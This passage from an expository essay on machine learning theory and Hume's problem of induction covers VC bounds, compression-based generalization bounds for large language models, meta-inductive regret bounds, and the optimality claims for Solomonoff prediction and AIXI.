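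A rule such as "safe if the slope is below t degrees" has infinitely many versions, one for each value of t, so counting rules no longer helps. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. A class *shatters* a set of cases if every possible labelling of those cases matches some rule in the class. Their measure, the *VC dimension*, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

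The slope rules have VC dimension 1. For any single patch, some rule labels it safe and another labels it unsafe, but no rule labels the steeper of two patches safe and the flatter one unsafe. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3.

By the "fundamental theorem" of statistical learning, training errors approach true errors for all rules in a class at once, whatever the distribution, exactly when the VC dimension d is finite. The margin is then at most a constant times

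√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m).

The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg gives the example of sine curves, which have one adjustable parameter, frequency, but an infinite VC dimension. A sine curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points.

### An argument for Occam's razor

Small classes come with strong guarantees, but they may contain nothing good. A common compromise is to split a rich class into a sequence H₁, H₂, … of classes with finite VC dimension, for example polynomials of degree 1, 2 and so on, and to give each a weight w(n), with the weights adding up to at most 1. *Structural risk minimisation* then picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty proportional to

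√((VC(Hₙ) + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m).

The penalty is larger for more flexible classes and shrinks as data accumulate. With high probability, the chosen hypothesis is nearly as good as the best one in the sequence of classes. The gap between the two depends on which class contains the best hypothesis, and the user doesn't know that class beforehand.

Sterkenburg uses this to defend Occam's razor. He argues that such a guarantee is worth having, and that getting one for a rich class requires trading some fit for simplicity. He proves that minimising training error alone can't provide the guarantee when the class has infinite VC dimension.

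The philosopher John Norton holds that a preference for simplicity helps only when background facts make the domain simple in the relevant sense. Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues seemed to support this in 2022, when they derived bounds that are sharper for a method that penalises complexity if the truth lies in the simple class, and sharper for the unpenalised method if it lies in the complex class. Sterkenburg answers that preferring simplicity can be a clever strategy even if the world isn't simple. With a suitable sequence of classes, the penalised method's error approaches the lowest possible error even if the truth is very complex.

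The argument works in this limited form, but it gives no reason to expect the laws of nature to be simple, because the user decides which hypotheses go into the small classes. Sterkenburg also grants that he hasn't ruled out every other method, and names cross-validation as a possible exception.

### Bayesian learners

For a Bayesian learner, the second input is a prior, and the class consists of the possibilities to which the prior gives positive weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two ways to interpret the prior.

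On the subjective reading, the weights are the user's actual degrees of belief. Bayesian predictions then have the lowest expected error according to those beliefs, so the user has no reason to predict differently. But this guarantee is an average over the prior, and it won't help a user whose beliefs are badly wrong.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, most practitioners take a pragmatic view, assuming that the class contains the truth but choosing the weights for convenience or good worst-case performance. Optimality then no longer follows from the definition, so it has to be proved. Many theorems show that, under weak conditions on the class and with suitable weights, the learner's beliefs concentrate around the true distribution at a known rate. The learner's error then approaches that of someone who knew the truth from the start.

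### How the assumptions fail

The bounds for classifiers assume that all examples, in training and in use, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The bounds are useful only if the hypothesis class also contains an accurate classifier.

If no rule in the class is accurate, the hypotheses are *misspecified*. The bound for empirical risk minimisation still holds but is no longer useful. If the best rule is wrong 30% of the time, a rule within 0.05 of it may be wrong 35% of the time. The problem shows up as a high error rate on the training data.

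A Bayesian learner may get no such warning. The robot in the earlier example considers only two possible buildings. In the first, the lift comes promptly nine times out of ten, and in the second, three times out of ten. If the true figure is six out of ten, then after 100 trips with 60 prompt arrivals, the robot puts the odds at about 150,000 to 1 in favour of the second building. It is almost certain of something false, and more data will make it more certain. If the ramp works half the time, the robot will take the ramp from then on, although the lift is better.

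Independence also fails easily. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 370 in about 12 seconds, but they all show the same stretch of corridor and give the robot little more information than one picture would. Sterkenburg reports that Grünwald considers the assumption reasonable in some situations, while the statistician Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. The assumption is especially doubtful for an agent that acts, because its choices affect what it sees next.

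*Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in training and those in use, is the more dangerous failure because it doesn't show up in the training errors. Suppose 1% of the training patches are glass staircases, and the robot's rule wrongly calls all of them safe but makes no other mistakes. Its error is 1%, well within the bound. In a new building where 30% of the patches are glass staircases, its error is 30%, and each error could cause a fall. If no kind of patch is more than c times as common in the new building as in training, the error there is at most c times the old one. If the new building has kinds of patches that never occurred in training, no such c exists, and the bound doesn't limit the error on those patches.

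### How far the bounds reach for large networks

For deep neural networks, VC bounds are either impossible to compute or *vacuous*, meaning no better than what guessing would achieve, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, note. More successful bounds measure how far one can compress the trained network. If a compression scheme chosen before seeing the data can write the network in C bits, the network gets a weight of about 2^(−C), and the finite-class argument gives roughly

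true loss ≤ training loss + Δ√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where Δ is the range of the loss.

In early 2024 such bounds covered only language models so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Later that year, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point, instead of each document. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, with each weight rounded to two bits, it guaranteed a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token at 7 billion parameters and 6.39 at 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The larger model's guarantee is weaker because its description is ten times as long. These bounds apply only to predicting the next token after contexts that occur in the data, so they don't cover new documents.

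Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reversed the trend with model size by using a sharper inequality that accounts for variation in the loss. In their typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing would give about 11. *Requential Coding* (2026) reduces the bound on this gap to 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters, using a compression method based on self-generated training data.

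Other recent bounds are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 13.60 bits per token on the loss of Google's Gemma-2B. The measured loss is 6.43, and random guessing would give 17.97.

A compression bound also applies to the compressed network and not necessarily to the original, as noted in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). Bazinet and colleagues address this by certifying a simpler stand-in, then using unlabelled data to bound how often the original disagrees with it. They applied the method to networks up to the size of GPT-2.

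The results closest to a learning agent are for fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They then trained a second copy to imitate the result while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The bound is looser when the changes take more information to describe, but the original model doesn't add to that information because it was fixed beforehand. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the original model, at 95% confidence. In the database tasks, the model could send queries for up to five turns. The proof treats each whole task as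 one example, so only the tasks have to be independent, not the steps within them.

A plain test set can do better without any compression. For one fixed model and 4,096 fresh tasks from the same distribution, the margin at 95% confidence is about 2%. Compression bounds are more useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside for testing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes this case for models that check whether other models' outputs are safe. It certifies five such models on four benchmarks, and the tightness of the guarantees depends more on how complex the fine-tuning is than on the model's size.

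Both methods still need a fixed distribution. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if the distribution shifts, unless the user has labelled tasks from the new one, and they exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools. They also haven't shown that models much larger than 4 billion parameters can be compressed enough without losing accuracy.

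## The view that a learner can match the best available method

The bounds for classifiers fail when the distribution of cases shifts, but other guarantees in machine learning assume no distribution. They apply to a learner that has a list of prediction methods and can see how well each one does. In the long run, the learner's average error will be no worse than that of the best method on the list, whatever happens. Researchers call this setting "prediction with expert advice", and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used it to respond to Hume.

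Schurz concedes in *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable, meaning that it beats random guessing by some margin. He claims only that one method is optimal among those the learner has access to. In a world where every method fails, the optimal one is only the "best of a bad lot". He also opposes attempts to prove more, such as the philosopher Roger White's 2015 argument that far more of the possible sequences of events are friendly to induction than unfriendly. Schurz replied in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) that Wolpert's theorems refute this.

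### Reichenbach's defence of induction

The strategy goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s. Sterkenburg reconstructs his argument in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. Reichenbach defended the "straight rule", which estimates that an event's long-run frequency will equal its frequency to date. If it has rained on 30% of days, the rule estimates that it will rain on 30% of days in the long run. If the share of rainy days settles down to a limit, the straight rule will find it, and otherwise there is no limit for any method to find. So the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

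One weakness is that many other rules also converge to the limit, such as a rule that estimates 90% for the first thousand days and then switches to the straight rule. A worse problem is that a sequence without a limit can be easy to predict. Suppose one rainy day is followed by two dry days, four rainy ones, eight dry ones, and so on. The share of rainy days swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but a short program can predict every day correctly. No one can rule out in advance a clairvoyant who sees tomorrow's weather, either.

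Reichenbach answered that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's success and, by induction, expect it to continue. Sterkenburg objects that Reichenbach never made this precise, and that the straight rule would now have to both predict the weather and judge the forecasters. Schurz separates these tasks into *object-induction*, which predicts events from past events, and *meta-induction*, which bases its predictions on the available methods and their past success.

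This also changes the effect of Putnam's argument. For any learner, Putnam constructs a sequence that the learner gets wrong and another method that gets it right. A meta-inductivist with access to that other method will follow it. If the meta-inductivist lacks access, Schurz (*Metainduction*, 2020) considers the method irrelevant, since nobody can use a method they don't have.

### Why copying the leader can fail

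Suppose every day each method on the list forecasts the chance of rain as a number between 0 and 1. The learner sees these forecasts, gives its own, and then finds out whether it rains (1) or stays dry (0). The loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 on a rainy day and 0.8 on a dry one. The benchmark for regret is the method on the list with the lowest total loss over the whole period. That method may be much worse than the best possible forecaster.

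The simplest form of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record so far. Suppose the only methods are "Always rain" and "Always dry", and the learner copies "Always rain" when they are tied.

| Day | Correct so far: Always rain | Correct so far: Always dry | Learner's forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | rain | dry |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | dry | rain |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | rain | dry |
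| 4 | 1 | 2 | dry | rain |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | rain | dry |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | dry | rain |

The learner is wrong every day, while each method on the list is right half the time, so after 1,000 days the learner's regret is 500. Sterkenburg notes that copying the leader works well when the lead seldom changes, but here the learner switches too late every day.

Any rule for choosing between "rain" and "dry", however clever, is wrong every day on some sequence, and one of the two constant methods is right on at least half the days of that sequence. Allowing forecasts between the two avoids this problem. A learner that forecasts 0.5 every day loses 0.5 every day, which gives it zero regret on this sequence.

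If only yes-or-no predictions are possible, the learner can choose each one by tossing a weighted coin. The guarantee then covers only its expected loss, and holds only if the weather does not depend on the coin. Schurz thinks a solution to Hume's problem can't rely on this condition, so he proposes a group of forecasters who divide up the predictions. If the ideal forecast is 0.73, seven forecasters in a group of ten predict rain and three predict no rain. Because of rounding, the group's average loss can differ from that of the ideal forecast by up to 0.05 per day. Sterkenburg finds it simpler and more general to let one learner state probabilities.

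### Weighting methods by past success

The standard algorithm starts every method with a weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that controls how much a given loss reduces the weight. A method with a total loss of 20 therefore has weight e^(−20η). The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.

On the alternating sequence in the table, with η = 0.074, the forecasts alternate between 0.5 and about 0.48. Every second day, the forecast slightly favors the wrong outcome. Its regret after 1,000 days is about 9, compared with 500 for the learner that copies the leader.

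A short proof gives an upper bound on the regret for any sequence. Let W be the sum of the weights, L the learner's total loss after T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best of the N methods.

1. W starts at N. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), because it includes the weight of the best method.
2. Each round multiplies W by the weighted average of e^(−η × loss) over the methods. By a standard inequality for numbers between 0 and 1, known as Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the weighted average of the methods' losses.
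3. The learner's own loss in that round is at most a, because the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses. So after T rounds, W is at most N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8).
4. Comparing the two limits on W and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With 10 methods, the regret is at most about 34 after 1,000 rounds and about 339 after 100,000. The bound on average regret per round falls from 0.034 to 0.0034, so the regret is sublinear. The bound grows slowly with the number of methods. With a million methods instead of 10, it would rise from 34 to 83 after 1,000 rounds.

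The proof doesn't depend on where the outcomes come from, so the bound holds with certainty for every sequence, even if an opponent picks each day's weather after seeing the learner's forecast. Any sequence that makes the learner do badly must make every method on the list do nearly as badly. The proof does assume that the learner sees how each method did in every round and that the learner's choices don't affect how the methods do later. These assumptions often fail when a learner acts.

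Setting η in this version requires knowing T in advance. Schurz prefers a version that lowers η over time, and gives its average regret after n rounds with m methods as at most 1.77√(ln m / n). For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, that limits total regret to 85, compared with 34 for the version that requires T.

For some ways of scoring forecasts, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence is. If the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome, exponential weights with a suitable η are the same as Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. The learner's probability for the whole sequence is then the average of the methods' probabilities, so it is at least 1/N of the best method's probability. The total regret is therefore at most log₂ N bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten methods. Sterkenburg also points out that, for losses like the distance used above, the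 order of √(ln N / T) per round is the best possible in general, so no choice of weights can remove the short-run regret in the worst case.

Weighting methods in a way that seems natural can prevent the learner from ever matching the best one. Suppose it rains every day, and one method always forecasts a probability of rain of 1 while another always forecasts 0.5. If the learner weights them by their average success, 1 and 0.5, it will forecast 0.83 forever and lose 0.17 every day. Exponential weights avoid this because the worse method's share of the weight shrinks towards zero.

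### The step to ordinary induction

The theorem doesn't show that object-induction predicts well. If astrologers had the best record, a meta-inductivist would follow them. Schurz therefore adds the empirical premise that scientific methods have so far predicted better than divination, astrology and other non-inductive methods, so a meta-inductivist should now follow science. Schurz argues that this is not circular, because the proof of optimality did not rely on past success. In contrast, the circular defence of induction could equally be used to defend its opposite. Someone who always expects past patterns to reverse could use that method to conclude that, because it has failed so far, it will succeed from now on.

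Sterkenburg examines whether the second step follows. He first notes that long-run optimality is too weak, because it doesn't constrain what a method does in the near future and so would justify any forecast for tomorrow. The argument therefore needs the finite bounds.

Sterkenburg also distinguishes between giving a method the most weight and following its advice. With ten methods and the value of η that suits 1,000 rounds, science has about 30% of the total weight if it is ahead of each rival by 10 points, so the other nine can outvote it. If it is ahead by 50 points, it has about 99%. The argument therefore works only if science has been far more successful than its rivals, and he leaves open whether it has been.

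Even then, the argument supports following science only "for now". It can't show that science will keep outperforming other methods, and a meta-inductivist would abandon science if it started to fail. Sterkenburg still thinks such an argument, if successful, would arguably come closer to justifying induction than any earlier one.

Leah Henderson concludes in *Crossing Levels: Metainduction and the Problem of Induction* that meta-induction has not yet solved Hume's problem, because the second step relies on an "approximation condition" that she argues does not hold. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, answers that a weaker condition is enough. The argument needs some such condition because, as Sterkenburg's point about weights shows, a justification for the learner's own forecast carries over to science only if science's forecast is close to the learner's.

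People can also disagree about the methods' track records. The philosopher Brian Pitts argues that religious believers often trust prophecy on meta-inductive grounds, because of its reported successes. Schurz accepts that meta-induction would favour prophecy if prophecy had a better record, but he rejects the reports as hearsay or wishful thinking. The theorem can't resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that the learner knows how well each method did.

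A harder problem, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is a method that has matched every scientific forecast up to today but will predict the opposite from tomorrow. Its record is the same as that of science, so weighting methods by their records gives both the same weight. Tomoji Shogenji, who raised this objection, suggested adding one such method to the list for every possible switching date. Only one of them would depart from the scientific forecast for tomorrow, and the others would outweigh it. Schurz replies that this fails once methods can switch many times, because then as many of them predict rain tomorrow as predict no rain.

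His own solution is a version of exponential weights that tracks only a few basic methods. In the long run, it does about as well as the best way of switching between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than time. But somebody must first decide which methods are basic and which ones switch between basic methods. In his lectures, Schurz assumes a language that settles this and says that the problem of choosing the language needs a separate solution. This is a serious gap, because the choice of basic methods is an inductive bias, and the optimality theorem doesn't justify choosing one set over another.

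### Is meta-induction a free lunch?

Any forecast p loses 1 − p on a rainy day and p on a dry one, which averages 1/2. If every sequence of weather has the same weight, meta-induction therefore has an expected loss of 1/2 per day, as does every other method. Yet Schurz and Thorn (2017), in *A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, prove that in the long run meta-induction *dominates* every method on its list that ignores the other methods and can't see the future. That means it never does worse than such a method and does better on some sequences, which Wolpert's result appears to rule out.

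Schurz explains this by noting that the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods. For example, if it rains on at least 60% of days, a meta-inductivist that can follow either "Always rain" or a forecaster that always says 0.5 will eventually do better than that forecaster. About one in 35 100-day sequences has that much rain, but fewer than one in a billion 1,000-day sequences do. The share falls to zero in the limit, so gains on these sequences don't affect the average. Schurz points out that there are still uncountably many such sequences, and that they are the only ones in which an intelligent method has any chance of success. He thinks it unreasonable to rule them out from the start.

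This answer doesn't apply over a finite time, because regular sequences have positive probability and the averages are exactly equal. Schurz instead argues that meta-induction both does well when the world is regular and avoids heavy losses when it is irregular. He points to simulations he ran with Paul Thorn.

The two of them went through all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 yes-or-no events. The learner could follow a method that predicts the more common outcome so far, a method that predicts the less common one, or a method that always says 0.5. Every method, including the meta-inductive ones, averaged 10 points out of 20, as the theorem requires, but the spread of scores differed. Always saying 0.5 scored exactly 10 every time. Predicting the more common outcome scored very well on regular sequences but badly on some others. Exponential weights seldom fell far below 10 and scored well above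 it on the regular sequences, though not as high as the best method there.

In another simulation, events could take the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the score was based on squared error. The averages over all sequences were no longer equal:

| Method | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Always predict 0.5 | 17.87 |
| Exponential weights | 17.78 |
| Copy the leader | 17.50 |
| Predict the average so far | 17.49 |
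| Predict as far as possible from the average so far | 13.12 |

Always predicting the middle value comes first because most of these sequences have no pattern to exploit. The results support Schurz's claim that meta-induction gives up little in irregular worlds, but meta-induction doesn't have the highest average under equal weights.

Schurz and his colleague also used real forecasts from an Australian football competition, with 1,514 matches and 31 regular participants. The best participant had an average score of 0.617, copying the leader scored 0.613, and exponential weights scored 0.606. Exponential weights therefore fell 0.011 short of the best participant, well within the 0.084 that Schurz's bound allowed. Copying the leader did slightly better than exponential weights because nobody was trying to defeat it. With squared error, exponential weights did better.

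Wolpert explains the free lunch differently. His theorems compare each method's average error across worlds, and they allow the errors of two methods to be correlated. Suppose that method A beats method B by 10 points in one world and loses to it by 1 point in ten others. Their averages are equal, but A is never more than 1 point behind B, while B can be 10 points behind A. Wolpert calls such differences "head-to-head minimax distinctions" and says that expert advice offers guarantees of this kind. In his view, standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer A, so Schurz has not solved Hume's problem. He adds that the guarantees are weak for real science because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch.

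Schurz accepts that Wolpert's idea comes close to his own account of the short run, so they agree on the mathematics. They disagree about whether a small worst-case regret is a reason to choose a method. Wolpert is right about someone who has a definite prior and cares only about expected loss. But someone who can't defend any prior needs another way to choose, and it is sensible to choose a method that limits how far they can fall behind the best one available.

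The same point helps with their dispute over whether to treat all patterns of rain or all frequencies of rain as equally likely. Schurz favours neither prior, because a meta-inductivist can put both on its list. The pattern prior gives rain a probability of 50% every day, while the frequency prior gives it (rainy days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2). Over 100 days with 70 rainy ones, their total logarithmic losses are 100 bits and about 91 bits. With 50 rainy days, the losses are 100 bits and about 103 bits. A learner that starts with equal weights on the two is never more than 1 bit behind the better one, so it doesn't have to choose between them beforehand.

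Because anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation under some priors, Wolpert also rejects the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. Schurz calls this comparison a *tournament*, in which the two procedures compete without access to each other, whereas his theorem is about *games*, in which the meta-inductivist can see its rivals' predictions. A meta-inductivist that can see anti-cross-validation's predictions will come to do as well as anti-cross-validation wherever that is the best method. This answers the objection, but only by adding anti-cross-validation to the list of methods the learner can access. Wolpert could then define a new rival that selects the worst method from the enlarged list, and the learner would have no guarantee against that rival until it had access to it too.

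### Bad lists and endless lists

A learner that relies on ten poor methods will do about as badly as they do. If the best of the ten loses 0.45 per round, the bound for 1,000 rounds allows the learner to lose 0.484 per round, which is barely better than always predicting 0.5. Schurz agrees that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods and recommends it as an addition to them. He mentions a 2010 computer tournament in which programs that learned from others beat programs that learned on their own, but did worse when they had only each other to learn from.

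The list must also not be too long. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that no learner can in general be optimal relative to infinitely many methods. The problem already appears with a finite list that contains one method for each possible sequence of outcomes over T days. One of these 2^T methods must be right every day. The regret bound is then about 0.59T, which is useless, because a learner that always forecasts 0.5 never has regret above 0.5T. A better algorithm could not help, because a list that contains every possible forecast gives no information about tomorrow.

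Schurz first replied that human beings can only consider finitely many methods. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) argued that this isn't enough. People keep inventing new methods, so the argument needs a form of optimality that still holds as methods are added.

Schurz's *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) gives a guarantee for a learner whose list of methods keeps growing. The average regret still goes to zero if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially, so that its logarithm becomes negligible compared with the number of rounds. When a new method arrives, the learner treats it as if it had done exactly as well as the learner itself up to that point, so the rounds it missed neither help nor hurt it. If one new method arrives every round, the bound on average regret after 10,000 rounds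 is about 0.054. If the number of methods doubles every round, the bound never falls below 1 and so guarantees nothing. The paper also covers some infinite lists, in which the methods fall into groups that make the same predictions and the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

This is a good answer to Sterkenburg's worry about science, because scientists don't double their stock of theories every day, but it doesn't cover every method that a computer could run. A learner can include infinitely many methods if it gives them unequal starting weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With logarithmic loss, its regret relative to a method with starting weight w is at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is 100 bits for the hundredth method on this list. Sterkenburg prefers equal weights where they are possible, because they give the strongest single guarantee for all methods. With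 an infinite list, no single guarantee covers every method, and how much the learner may lose relative to the best method depends on that method's starting weight.

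## The view that one agent can be optimal in every computable environment

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses the universal prior, which gives a starting weight to every probability rule that a computer can calculate. If a computable rule produces the data, the length of that rule's shortest program limits the predictor's total error. From 2000 onwards, Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action and argued that the resulting agent, AIXI, is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The guarantee for prediction has held up, but most of the guarantees for AIXI turned out to be true of every agent or to depend on the choice of prior.

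### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff's predictor gives a sequence x the weighted average of the probabilities that all the computable rules ν give it:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Suppose first that the true rule μ involves no chance, as with the digits of π, and that the predictor always guesses the symbol it considers most likely. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a short proof that it makes at most K(μ) errors:

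1. The mixture's probability for the sequence so far starts at 1. It never falls below w(μ), because the mixture includes the true rule with weight w(μ), and that rule gives the actual sequence probability 1.
2. When the predictor guesses wrong, it considered another symbol at least as likely as the actual one. The actual symbol therefore had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the sequence falls by at least half.
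3. This can happen at most log₂(1/w(μ)) = K(μ) times.

If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 100 errors, however long the sequence is.

If the true rule involves chance, let pₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and qₜ the predictor's probability. Then

expected total of (pₜ − qₜ)² over all t ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

For a 100-bit rule, the expected total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor is at most about 35, even over an endless sequence. On average, it can therefore be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times. Its regret is also small. If a forecaster who knows the true rule would make a million errors on average because the data are partly random, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 16,700 more on average, or 1.7%.

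Changing the reference machine weakens these bounds only slightly, because it raises K(μ), and with it the limit on errors, by at most the length of an interpreter. This increase doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, but it can matter in the short run, since a limit of 1,000 errors doesn't rule out getting all of the first 1,000 symbols wrong.

The bound assumes that the true rule is computable. The predictor itself is not computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument does not apply to it. Hutter concludes that Solomonoff found a universal solution to sequence prediction, if one ignores the computation required, and this seems right for long sequences.

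### How AIXI chooses actions

AIXI uses the same kind of mixture, but each ν is now an environment whose observations and rewards depend on what the agent does. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

AIXI is a policy that maximizes this average. To choose an action, it works through every possible action, every observation and reward that could follow, every action it could take next, and so on to the end of its planning horizon. It averages over the observations and rewards, using the mixture's probabilities, and takes the maximum over actions. After each real observation, it updates the environments' weights using Bayes' rule.

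The calculation also settles how much AIXI explores, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, without any separate rule for exploration. A small Bayesian agent shows how this works. Suppose the delivery robot earns 0.6 per trip on the ramp, and the lift is either always on time (reward 1) or always late (reward 0). With γ = 0.9, staying on the ramp has value 0.6. Trying the lift has value 1 if the lift is good. If the lift is bad, the robot loses one trip and goes back to the ramp, for a value of 0.54. So if the good lift has weight w, trying it is worth

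w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.54,

which is more than 0.6 if w is above about 13%. A robot that starts at 50% tries the lift at once. A robot that starts at 10% never does. Its trips on the ramp tell it nothing about the lift, so the weight stays at 10% forever, even if the lift is perfect.

### The optimality claims for AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls an agent universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no other program can learn significantly faster. He expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but said the claim still needed a precise statement and a proof. He proved a set of weaker properties instead.

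The first is Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proves this in one line in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. AIXI by definition has the highest weighted average performance across environments. Because every environment has positive weight, a policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average than AIXI, which is a contradiction.

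Hutter also proved a stronger property, *balanced Pareto optimality*. For every policy π,

Σ w(ν) [V(AIXI, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0.

Another agent can outperform AIXI in some environments only if its weighted losses in others are at least as large as its weighted gains. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 relative to AIXI in an environment with a 30-bit program and gains only in one with a 20-bit program. The simpler environment has about a thousand times the weight, so the agent can gain at most about 0.0001 there. If it instead loses 0.0001 in the simpler environment, it can gain at most about 0.1 in the more complex one.

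Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a definition of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure of how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Its score, now called *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible score. AIXI has that score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. The score is a weighted sum over worlds, as in Wolpert's formula, with the weights set by program length.

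The last property is *self-optimisation*. A policy is self-optimising in a class if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as the run gets longer. Hutter proved that if any policy at all is self-optimising in a class, so is the Bayesian policy that uses a mixture over that class. The key step is the inequality

Bayesian policy's shortfall in μ ≤ (1/w(μ)) × Σ w(ν) × (the other policy's shortfall in ν).

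For example, if ten buildings have equal weight and some policy comes within 0.001 of the best average reward in each, then the Bayesian policy comes within 0.01 in each. As the other policy's shortfall goes to zero, so does the Bayesian policy's.

When later rewards count for less, the theorem also requires the comparison policies to do well when they take over from the Bayesian agent, after the histories it produces. A policy that does well only because it explored carefully from the start does not meet this condition. According to Leike, the condition has caused great confusion.

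### Limits that Hutter recognised

The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy, as Hutter showed with an example of two environments. In one, a first action of 1 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and a first action of 0 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the effects are swapped. The agent must choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, so either action leads to hell in one of them.

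He also pointed out that Solomonoff's bound has no useful counterpart for agents, because program length alone doesn't limit how much reward an agent loses while it learns. For example, if a 20-bit code determines a sequence of symbols, a predictor that sees the sequence will make at most about 20 errors, apart from a constant, because each error can eliminate half of the remaining codes. But if the robot has to type the code into a door's keypad, and the door reveals only whether the code was right, each failed attempt eliminates just one code, so the robot may need more than a million attempts.

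Hutter responded by aiming for relative results. He argued that failing at a task no policy can solve does not count against AIXI. This is reasonable for heaven and hell, but it makes the case for AIXI depend on the remaining properties, Pareto optimality and the highest weighted score.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. This includes a robot that spins on the spot forever. For policies that don't choose at random, the proof goes as follows:

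1. Suppose some policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can produce. Take the first such history h, and let k be the step at which they differ.
2. Build an environment μ that replays the observations and rewards of h for the first k − 1 steps, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is the one π takes, every reward from then on is 1. If it is any other action, every reward from then on is 0.
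3. Both policies earn the same rewards before step k. Afterwards π always earns 1 and σ always earns 0, so π's value in μ is higher by γ^(k−1).
4. A program for μ only has to contain the finite history h and one action. So μ is computable even if π isn't, and it belongs to the class. Since σ does worse than π there, it can't do at least as well everywhere.

If γ is 0.9 and the policies first differ at step 11, π's advantage in μ is about 0.35. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random, by rewarding an action that π takes with a higher probability than σ does.

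The theorem is consistent with Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, because every other agent is Pareto optimal too. Hutter had described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but in this class of environments every agent meets it. The oatmeal example from the no-free-lunch theorems is a smaller case of the same problem, because a learner there can do better than another on one history only by doing worse on a different one.

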